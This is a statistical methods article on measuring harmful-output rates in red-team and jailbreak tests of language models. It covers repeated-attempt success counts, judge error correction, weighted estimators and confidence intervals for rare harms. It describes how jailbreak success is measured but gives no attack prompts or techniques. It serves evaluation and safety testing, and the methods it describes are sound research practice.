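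The 74.0% is not a harmful-output rate. A prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of harm has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 10,000 attempts, and would then count as much as a prompt that fails every time. For K attempts per prompt, the quantity is

θ_K = E_p[1 − (1 − h)^K]

In the running example, θ₁₀ is 4.2% if all prompts within a group are equally risky, but 0.595% if the same prompts always fail. Both cases have the same θ, so testers can't convert between θ and θ₁₀ without knowing how h varies between prompts.

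Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B counted success differently for each. The first attack had a success rate of 89%, but it counted as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request was harmful. The second had a success rate of 31% with a single response per request. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

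They then sampled responses to 100 unmodified harmful requests under 49 decoding settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. In another experiment, 83% of 160 unmodified requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

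An any-success measure is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who keeps trying. Testers can estimate it with the same prompt weights by setting y to 1 when any of a prompt's K outputs is harmful. Each prompt then contributes one observation.

Many attempts also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, a prompt that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the measured success rate of repeating unchanged requests depended on how the answers were judged. It was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

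### Judging errors

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that it flags an output that really is harmful. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Harmful outputs make up a share θ of the total and harmless ones 1 − θ, so the share that the judge flags is on average

observed rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

If the judge misses some fraction of harmful outputs, the estimate falls by that fraction, but false positives add almost the same amount however rare harm is. Suppose the true rate θ is 0.1% and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The observed rate is then 0.1% + 0.0999%, or about 0.2%, which is twice the true rate. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 0.2%.

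Confirming a false positive rate this low takes many labels. If the judge flags none of 3,000 outputs that people labeled harmless, the 95% upper limit on f is still about 0.1%.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked an automated judge against 600 responses labelled by human experts. After a blind second review of the 84 disagreements, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of harmful responses. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cybersecurity to 33% for biology. The review also reversed 18 of the original human labels. The review did not cover responses on which the judge and the first human agreed, so any shared mistakes remain and the true error rates could be higher.

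A judge with those error rates would report the running example's 0.595% as 2.7%. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because most answers there are clearly harmless. The 600 responses came from jailbreak tests, where even harmless answers can resemble harmful ones.

A judge's error rates can also differ between models, which distorts comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems that both produce harmful outputs 50% of the time. With a judge that is 80% accurate on each system, the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed harm for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second.

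#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. Testers estimate s and f from a calibration set that has human labels as well as the judge's verdicts. For n independent outputs, m₁ harmful calibration outputs and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

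[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where r is the observed rate. The first term is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and the other two come from estimating f and s. Dividing by (s − f)² increases all three.

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate labels a uniform sample of 2,000 outputs from the running example, the observed rate averages 0.575%. This is close to the true rate of 0.595% because the false positives nearly offset the missed harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the two errors cancel exactly when the true rate θ equals f/(f + 1 − s), which is 0.50% here. The raw estimate is biased upward when θ is below that value and downward when it is above.

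The correction removes the remaining bias but increases the standard error. The standard error would be 0.172 percentage points with a perfect judge. It rises to 0.212 if testers know s and f exactly, and to 0.247 if they estimate them from 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. Nearly all of the second increase comes from estimating f, because the term for s contains θ², which is very small when the harm is rare. Human labels are therefore most useful on harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues propose estimating both error rates in a small pilot, then allocating the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

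If the judge's false-positive rate f is 0.1%, even a calibration set of 1,000 harmless outputs contains only one false positive on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. When there are none, the estimates of f and its variance are both zero, and the correction subtracts nothing. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration group when they calculate the interval.

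The correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, meaning that the judge flags harmful outputs only slightly more often than harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on the test and calibration sets. The multiple is chosen to reduce the variance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such alternatives can have lower variance, but show that they can be biased when the calibration set differs from the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the two sets to contain different shares of harmful outputs, as long as s and f are the same in both.

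If the observed rate is below f, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a false positive rate of 3.2% to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set any negative result to zero. Its intervals come from resampling whole papers and redrawing the classifier's error rates, so they account for both clustering and judging error. In a more extreme case, described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. With no flags to scale up, the correction gives zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity.

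#### False positives on heavily weighted prompts

In the enriched sample, a false positive on an ordinary prompt raises the estimate 19 times as much as one on a flagged prompt. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 ordinary prompts produce about one false positive and about one truly harmful output. Ordinary prompts account for 95% of the upward bias from false positives.

These errors also reduce the gain from enrichment. The true design effect is close to the mean weight of the outputs that the judge labels harmful, and false positives on ordinary prompts raise that mean from 0.39 to 0.59. Even if the testers know f exactly and subtract it, the standard error of the stratified estimate rises from 0.106 to 0.142 points. For a uniform sample, it would rise only from 0.172 to 0.186.

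A single judging error matters much more when the prompt has a very large weight. In the missing-language example, one false positive on a prompt with weight 100 would add about 5 percentage points to an estimate of a 0.596% rate. Testers should therefore check flagged outputs from heavily weighted prompts first. This takes little work in the running example, where the judge flags only about two of the 1,000 ordinary outputs. Finding harm that the judge missed takes more work, because testers have to label some of the outputs it did not flag.

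Judging errors can also be correlated. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaks with meaningless strings of characters may produce confused answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. A judge that makes this mistake on one variant of a template may make it on all 20. The variance formula for the corrected rate assumes independent errors, so it would then underestimate the variance.

The calibration set also needs weights if the judge's error rates differ between groups. Suppose the judge detects every harmful output but wrongly labels some harmless outputs as harmful: 0.1% of those from ordinary prompts and 2% of those from flagged prompts. The weighted observed rate is 0.780%. Almost half of the harmless outputs in the enriched sample come from flagged prompts, so testers who calibrate on it without weights would estimate the false-positive rate f at 1.0% and get a corrected rate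 of −0.22%. Weighting the calibration outputs in the same way as the test prompts gives an f of 0.186% and a corrected rate of 0.595%.

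## Standard errors and intervals that use the outcomes

Once a judge has labelled the outputs, testers can estimate the uncertainty from the labels and weights together. This takes little more work than Kish's formula and usually gives a much better standard error. It can still fail when the harmful outputs that matter most are so rare that a sample may contain none of them. All the calculations below treat the judge's labels as correct.

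### The linearised variance

For the self-normalised estimator, the standard error takes four steps.

1. Compute the estimate, θ̂ = Σwy / Σw.
2. For each output, multiply the weight by the outcome's deviation from the estimate, giving w(y − θ̂).
3. Square these products, add them up and divide by (Σw)². The result is the *linearised variance*.
4. Take the square root.

As a single formula,

standard error = √[Σ w²(y − θ̂)²] / Σw

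This is the sample version of the large-sample variance E_p[w(y − θ)²]/n, so it includes the relation between weights and outcomes, which Kish's formula leaves out. The table shows the calculation for the running example, with 1,000 prompts from each group and an estimate of 0.595%.

| Outputs | Number | w(y − θ̂) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmful | 1 | 1.889 | 3.567 |
| Ordinary, harmless | 999 | −0.011 | 0.128 |
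| Flagged, harmful | 100 | 0.099 | 0.988 |
| Flagged, harmless | 900 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 4.683 |

The weights add up to 2,000, so the standard error is √4.683 / 2,000, or 0.108 percentage points, compared with 0.231 from Kish's formula. Dobi and colleagues compute Pinterest's daily intervals the same way, except for a factor of n/(n − 1) that makes no difference in samples this large.

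The known-total estimator has a simpler formula, because its denominator is fixed:

standard error = √[Σ w²y − nθ̂²] / n

Here Σw²y is 3.61 from the ordinary prompt plus 1.00 from the flagged ones. The standard error is √(4.61 − 0.07) / 2,000, or 0.107 points. Rebeschini gives both variances in lecture slides and notes that the sample versions are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the number of draws grows. If testers fix the number of prompts in each group, the stratified formula used earlier gives 0.106 points.

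### The outcome-specific effective sample size

Elvira and colleagues suggest repairing the effective sample size by multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being averaged. For a yes-or-no outcome, this leaves only the harmful outputs:

outcome-specific effective sample size = (Σwy)² / Σw²y

In the running example it is 11.9² / 4.61, or about 31. The sample contains 101 harmful outputs, but their weights are so unequal that they are worth only about 31 equally weighted ones. For the known-total estimator, a little algebra turns this number directly into a relative error:

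(standard error / θ̂)² = 1 / (outcome-specific effective sample size) − 1/n

When harm is rare, the 1/n term is negligible, so the standard error is about the estimate divided by the square root of the outcome-specific effective sample size. An effective sample size of 31 gives a standard error of 18% of the estimate, compared with 29% for a uniform sample with the expected 12 harmful outputs.

The self-normalised estimator has a similar formula with one extra term:

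(standard error / θ̂)² = (1 − 2θ̂) / (outcome-specific effective sample size) + 1 / (Kish effective sample size)

Kish's figure is therefore part of the correct formula, but its term is usually small. In the running example the term is 1/1,105, less than 3% of the total. If all the harm came from flagged prompts, the sample would have about 119 harmful outputs of equal weight, and Kish's term would be a tenth of the total. The term can make up most of the total if a few harmless prompts have very large weights.

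The 31 agrees with the earlier comparison, in which 5,050 uniform draws, with about 30 harmful outputs, matched the precision of this sample.

### Samples that miss the rarest harmful outputs

In the example, the one harmful output from an ordinary prompt contributes more than three quarters of the linearised variance. If ordinary prompts produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 such prompts has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing none.

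If the flagged group still gives its expected 100 harmful outputs, the estimate in such a sample is 0.500% and the linearised standard error is 0.052 percentage points. The true standard error, over all samples, is still about 0.11 percentage points. The outcome-specific effective sample size rises from 31 to 100, so a sample without the most important observation looks much more informative than one that includes it.

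The usual interval, θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, contains the true rate in about 84% of samples instead of 95%. Nearly all the intervals that miss end below the true rate, which is the worse direction for a safety claim. An upper limit set at θ̂ + 1.645 standard errors should exceed the true rate in 95% of samples but does so in only about 79%. According to *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009), one-sided limits can be even harder to construct than two-sided ones because the estimate's distribution is skewed.

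Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, note that the American Community Survey, the largest household sample survey in the United States, also uses intervals of this type. For small proportions and moderate samples, the coverage of these intervals is often far below the nominal level, and their lower ends can be negative.

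Raising the number of ordinary prompts from 1,000 to 3,000 would cut the chance of finding no harmful outputs among them from 37% to 5%. Drawing more flagged prompts would not reduce that chance.

Low estimates also tend to come with small standard errors, so they can get too much weight when testers combine several rounds of a test. A standard method weights each round by one over its estimated variance. Owen warns that this is unsafe because the estimated variance is typically correlated with the estimate. In the running example, the combined result would settle at about 0.52% instead of 0.595%, and more rounds would not correct it. Owen's alternative gives the k-th round a weight proportional to √k, which doesn't depend on the results.

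#### The bootstrap inherits the problem

If none of the 1,000 ordinary outputs is harmful, the bootstrap standard error is again about 0.05 points, even though the bootstrap uses no variance formula. Every resample is drawn from the observed outputs, so none can contain a harmful ordinary output.

The bootstrap works better when the sample contains at least one harmful ordinary output. The worked sample contains one, which about 37% of resamples leave out and the others include once or more. This happens to match the real variation between samples. The middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates run from about 0.43% to 0.84%. This interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should for a skewed distribution.

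Dobi and colleagues use the bootstrap for intervals that are "robust to heavy-tailed weights". The bootstrap can be more robust than a normal approximation, but only to large weights on sampled prompts that had harmful outcomes. In a simulation of health surveys, *Variance estimation for effective coverage measures* found that intervals from the ordinary bootstrap consistently contained the true value too rarely. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model, failed mainly with small samples or proportions near 0 or 1. The linearised approach did better than both in that simulation, although it has the same weakness in the red-team example.

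Pinterest's system also checks for the opposite error by flagging estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violating posts. Experts then review those posts before anyone accepts a rise in the rate as real. Reviewers cannot check individual outputs this way when the harmful output is missing from the sample.

#### A variance of zero

If the sample contains no harmful outputs, every deviation is zero. The linearised and bootstrap variances are then also zero, and both methods wrongly give an interval of 0% to 0%.

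In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem when they tested whether language models can detect money laundering. One of their two synthetic datasets has 1,015,669 test transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. They kept all the illicit transactions, sampled 2,502 legitimate ones, and used weights to restore the original proportions. Some models flagged every legitimate transaction sampled from a group, which made that group's estimated variance zero even though those models might not have flagged every unsampled transaction.

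For each group, they calculated the range of total flagged transactions compatible with the number flagged in the sample. The limits of this range are exact for simple random sampling within a group. They then added up the groups' limits. To keep the overall error below 5%, they divided the 5% equally among the three sampled groups and five repeated runs.

In a separate check on conventional classifiers with known true results, these intervals contained the true value in 99.6% to 100% of 500 samples, but they were very wide. At the released sample size, the intervals for F1, a score that combines precision and recall, were 27 to 55 percentage points wide, although the typical error of the estimate was at most 2.6 points.

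The intervals are wide because the samples leave the number of false alarms uncertain. The released sample includes only 713 of the 334,638 legitimate transactions in one group. If a classifier wrongly flags none of the 713, the method still allows for about 3,000 false alarms in the whole group, more than twice the number of illicit transactions in the dataset. The point estimates were accurate because the classifiers made few or no such errors, but the samples alone could not show that.

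### Intervals for small counts

#### Exact limits within each group

The same approach suits a red-team test with a few groups of prompts. For x harmful outputs in n draws, the *Clopper–Pearson* interval excludes only the harm rates that would make a count as extreme as x too unlikely. It is called exact because it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, for any sample size. Testers compute one interval per group, multiply its ends by the group's share of the target distribution, and add the lower ends together and the upper ends together.

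With two groups, each interval needs a confidence level of 97.5% to guarantee 95% overall. If there are no harmful outputs among 1,000 ordinary prompts, the upper limit for that group is

1 − 0.0125^(1/1,000) = 0.44%

For 100 harmful outputs among 1,000 flagged prompts, the upper limit is 12.3%. The combined upper limit is 0.95 × 0.44% + 0.05 × 12.3%, or 1.03%, and the combined lower limit is 0.40%. The usual interval for this sample is 0.40% to 0.60%.

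These limits assume independent draws and a single weight within each group. They are wider than necessary because adding them allows both groups to be at their upper limits at once, and the excess width grows quickly with the number of groups. If a test has ten equally large groups with 200 draws each and finds no harmful outputs, adding one-sided limits gives an upper limit of 2.6%, while treating the 2,000 equally weighted draws as one sample gives 0.15%.

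*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* studies this problem in medical data, with few events in a small number of large, unequal groups, and warns that methods based on the normal approximation may be inadequate. Krishnamoorthy, Lee and Zhang (2014), in *Closed-form fiducial confidence intervals for some functions of independent binomial parameters*, give approximate intervals for weighted sums of proportions that need only percentiles of the beta distribution. One such calculation takes the square root of the sum of the groups' squared deviations, because both groups are unlikely to be extreme together. In the running example, the resulting interval contains the true rate in about 95% of samples, while the added exact limits do so in more than 99%. Unlike the exact limits, however, it does not guarantee coverage, and its upper limit can be too low when there are no harmful outputs.

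#### Binomial limits with an effective sample size

If a test has too many different weights to form groups, testers can convert the weighted sample into an equivalent unweighted one and then use an ordinary binomial interval. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed this for surveys. The calculation is

n* = θ̂(1 − θ̂) / (estimated variance), x* = n*θ̂

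and the Clopper–Pearson formula then uses x* and n* in place of the actual counts. In the worked sample, n* is 5,050 and x* is 30, which gives an interval of 0.40% to 0.85%.

In limited simulations by Graubard and Korn, these intervals contained the true value more reliably than normal, logit and Poisson intervals did. Their applications included estimates of HIV prevalence and cocaine use from US health surveys. Other statisticians put n* into the *Wilson* interval, which contains every rate P that satisfies

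(θ̂ − P)² ≤ 1.96² × P(1 − P) / n*

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* uses an equation of this form. For the worked sample, the interval is 0.42% to 0.85%. Unlike the usual interval, a Wilson interval cannot include negative rates. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001) consider the Wilson interval well founded for simple random samples but describe its extension to weighted data as ad hoc (*Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*).

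Both versions correct the shape of the interval but still base its width on the estimated variance. If no ordinary outputs are harmful, the estimated variance is far too small, and n* rises to about 18,400 even though only 2,000 outputs were judged. The interval is then 0.40% to 0.61%, hardly better than the usual one. An analyst could cap n* at the number of outputs, but in the worked sample this would widen the interval to about 0.31% to 1.04%, as though the testers had sampled uniformly.

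A large spread in the weights raises further doubts about Korn and Graubard's method. Statistics New Zealand wanted to use it in a 1999 gambling survey that estimated the rates of problem and pathological gambling at 1.3% and 0.5%. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes the agency's concern that its survey, which had small clusters and highly variable weights, differed greatly from those Korn and Graubard had simulated. An enriched red-team test can differ even more from the simulated surveys.

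The default interval in survey software is not always the safer one. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used survey program, lists several intervals for small proportions, but the program's default is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error.

#### Limits that use the largest weight

The sampling rule determines the largest possible weight, so testers know it even when no prompt with that weight has produced harm. When there are no harmful outputs at all, this weight gives a simple limit on the harmful-output rate.

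No prompt has a weight above w_max, so the chance that a draw produces harm is at least θ/w_max. The chance of n harmless draws is therefore at most (1 − θ/w_max)ⁿ. Setting this to 2.5%, to match the upper end of a 95% interval, gives

upper limit = w_max × (1 − 0.025^(1/n)) ≈ 3.7 × w_max / n

This is 0.35% for the running example, compared with 0.18% for a uniform sample of 2,000. So when neither test produces a harmful output, a test that draws risky prompts more often supports a weaker claim about the overall rate than a uniform test does, because it includes fewer ordinary prompts.

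*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends the corresponding formula for trials without treatment failures, with an effective number of patients in place of n. For weighted prompts, the safe effective number is n/w_max. In the running example this is 1,053, close to the 1,105 from Kish's formula. In the missing-language example, one prompt can have a weight of 100, so the safe number is only 20, but Kish's formula gives 2,000 if the sample contains no prompts in that language. A common convention in survey software is to use the full n when the estimate is zero, which can overstate the effective number in the same way.

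When a sample contains some harmful outputs, a method for death rates is useful. An age-adjusted death rate is a weighted sum of deaths across age groups, some of which may have very few. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods*, call the Fay–Feuer gamma interval the gold standard for these rates. It approximates the distribution of the weighted rate with a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has no negative values. For the upper limit, it adds one imaginary death to the age group where a death has the largest weight.

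In the red-team example, the imaginary event is a harmful output from an ordinary prompt. It adds 0.095 percentage points to the estimate and the square of that amount to the variance. The interval for the sample without such an output becomes 0.41% to 0.82%, which contains the true rate. If the sample contains no harmful outputs at all, the upper limit is 0.35%, the same as the limit above. The method assumes that the counts follow Poisson distributions, which is a good approximation for rare independent events. The interval is usually conservative, and Talih and colleagues evaluate modifications meant to shorten or simplify it.

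A stricter guarantee comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, who work on control systems such as cruise control and drones. They adapt an *empirical Bernstein bound*, which limits how far an average can be from its expected value without assuming normality. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

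θ̂ + √[2V ln(2/β) / n] + 7 w_max ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)]

where θ̂ is the known-total estimate and V is the sample variance of w times y. For the worked sample and a β of 5%, the three terms are 0.595%, 0.289 and 0.818 points, so the upper limit is 1.70%. The last term does not depend on the outcomes, which protects against an estimated variance that is too small, but here it is larger than the estimate.

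The limit holds for any number of independent draws if the weights are bounded, but it needs a large sample to be useful. In the drone simulation, Dietrich and colleagues made a million draws and set the error probability at one in a million. Their upper limit was 1.38%, while uniform sampling with an exact binomial limit gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. At 2,000 draws, uniform sampling gives the lower limit. A uniform sample with 12 harmful outputs would give a 95% upper limit of 0.97%.

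The table compares the methods on three possible samples, each with 1,000 prompts from each group. The first two samples each have 100 harmful outputs from flagged prompts, and the true rate for them is 0.595%. The sample in the last column would suit a model with a much lower rate.

| Method | One harmful ordinary output | No harmful ordinary outputs | No harmful outputs at all |
|---|---|---|---|
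| Estimate ± 1.96 linearised standard errors | 0.38–0.81% | 0.40–0.60% | 0–0% |
| Clopper–Pearson with n* | 0.40–0.85% | 0.40–0.61% | 0–0.18% |
| Group deviations combined as squares | 0.48–0.96% | 0.45–0.76% | 0–0.24% |
| Fay–Feuer gamma interval | 0.40–1.00% | 0.41–0.82% | 0–0.35% |
| Exact group limits, added | 0.40–1.22% | 0.40–1.03% | 0–0.44% |
| Empirical Bernstein, upper limit only | 1.70% | 1.45% | 0.82% |

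The gamma interval is a reasonable default for a test with a few groups and few harmful outputs, and the added exact limits suit claims that need a guarantee. If there are dozens of harmful outputs at every weight level, the linearised interval is adequate and simpler.

None of these methods can make up for a design that hardly ever draws some prompts. In the missing-language example, a sample with four harmful outputs and no prompts in that language would have an upper limit of about 18% with the gamma method and above 43% with the Bernstein method. Both limits reflect the uncertainty, but the testers would need more draws in that language to reach a useful conclusion. Both also require the weight of 100 from the sampling plan, because the largest weight in the sample is 0.98.

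### Resampling whole templates

If a test includes several variants of each template, the linearised variance has to treat a template as one unit. Testers add up w(y − θ̂) over all the prompts from a template *before* squaring:

standard error = √[Σ over templates (Σ w(y − θ̂) within the template)²] / Σw

Failures that occur together are added before squaring, so they increase the variance, as they should. The bootstrap version resamples whole templates with replacement, keeping all of each template's prompts and outputs. If testers chose a fixed number of templates from each group, they should resample within the groups. Repeated outputs from one prompt, or several turns from one conversation, should also be kept together.

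With few templates, the variance estimate is itself uncertain. Survey software accounts for this using the *degrees of freedom*, usually the number of clusters minus the number of groups. SAS multiplies n* by the squared ratio of two critical values from the t distribution, one for the number of observations and one for the degrees of freedom. This lowers n* by about 2% with 50 templates in each group and by 28% with five in each.

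As in Kaur's example, clustering also makes a count of zero more likely. Suppose the 1,000 ordinary prompts are 20 variants of each of 50 templates, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Under a beta-binomial model, the chance of no harmful ordinary outputs rises from 37% to 58%. Even if the sample contains one such output, we can't tell from it whether these failures cluster. The true standard error in this design is 0.181 points, but resampling templates would typically give about 0.125 when the sample has only one harmful ordinary output.

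The exact group limits no longer apply to the 1,000 prompts, because the draws are not independent. Testers can restore independence by using one randomly chosen variant of each template. If none of the resulting 50 prompts produces a harmful output, the upper limit for the ordinary group is 8.4% instead of 0.44%. Testers could lower this limit by adding templates, but not by adding variants of the same 50.

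### What to publish

Readers can judge a weighted harmful-output rate only if they know how the testers sampled and what they found at each level of weight. A report should include:

- **The target distribution and sampling rule.** State the dates and exclusions of any traffic log, the probability of drawing each kind of prompt, and whether the testers changed the rule during the test. Keep prompts without known weights out of the estimate.
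- **Raw counts by group or weight range.** Give the number of prompts, judged outputs and harmful outputs in each. "One harmful output from 1,000 ordinary prompts" tells a reader more about the uncertainty than "101 harmful outputs".
- **The estimate and its interval.** Name the estimator and the interval method, and choose the method before seeing the results. Report unweighted figures separately. In the data of Nitarach and colleagues, a model that flagged every transaction would have a precision of 33.3% in the enriched sample but 0.12% in the full test set.
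- **Both effective sample sizes.** The outcome-specific one describes the precision of this harm's rate, and Kish's describes how uneven the weights are.
- **The largest weight.** Give the largest value that the design allows as well as the largest in the sample.
- **The independent units.** State how many templates, prompts and outputs per prompt the test used, and which of these the variance calculation treated as independent.
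- **The judge's error rates.** Include the size of the calibration set and say whether the estimate corrects for them.
- **A table of weights and verdicts.** One row per output, with its weight, group, template and label, lets others recompute the interval without seeing the prompts themselves.
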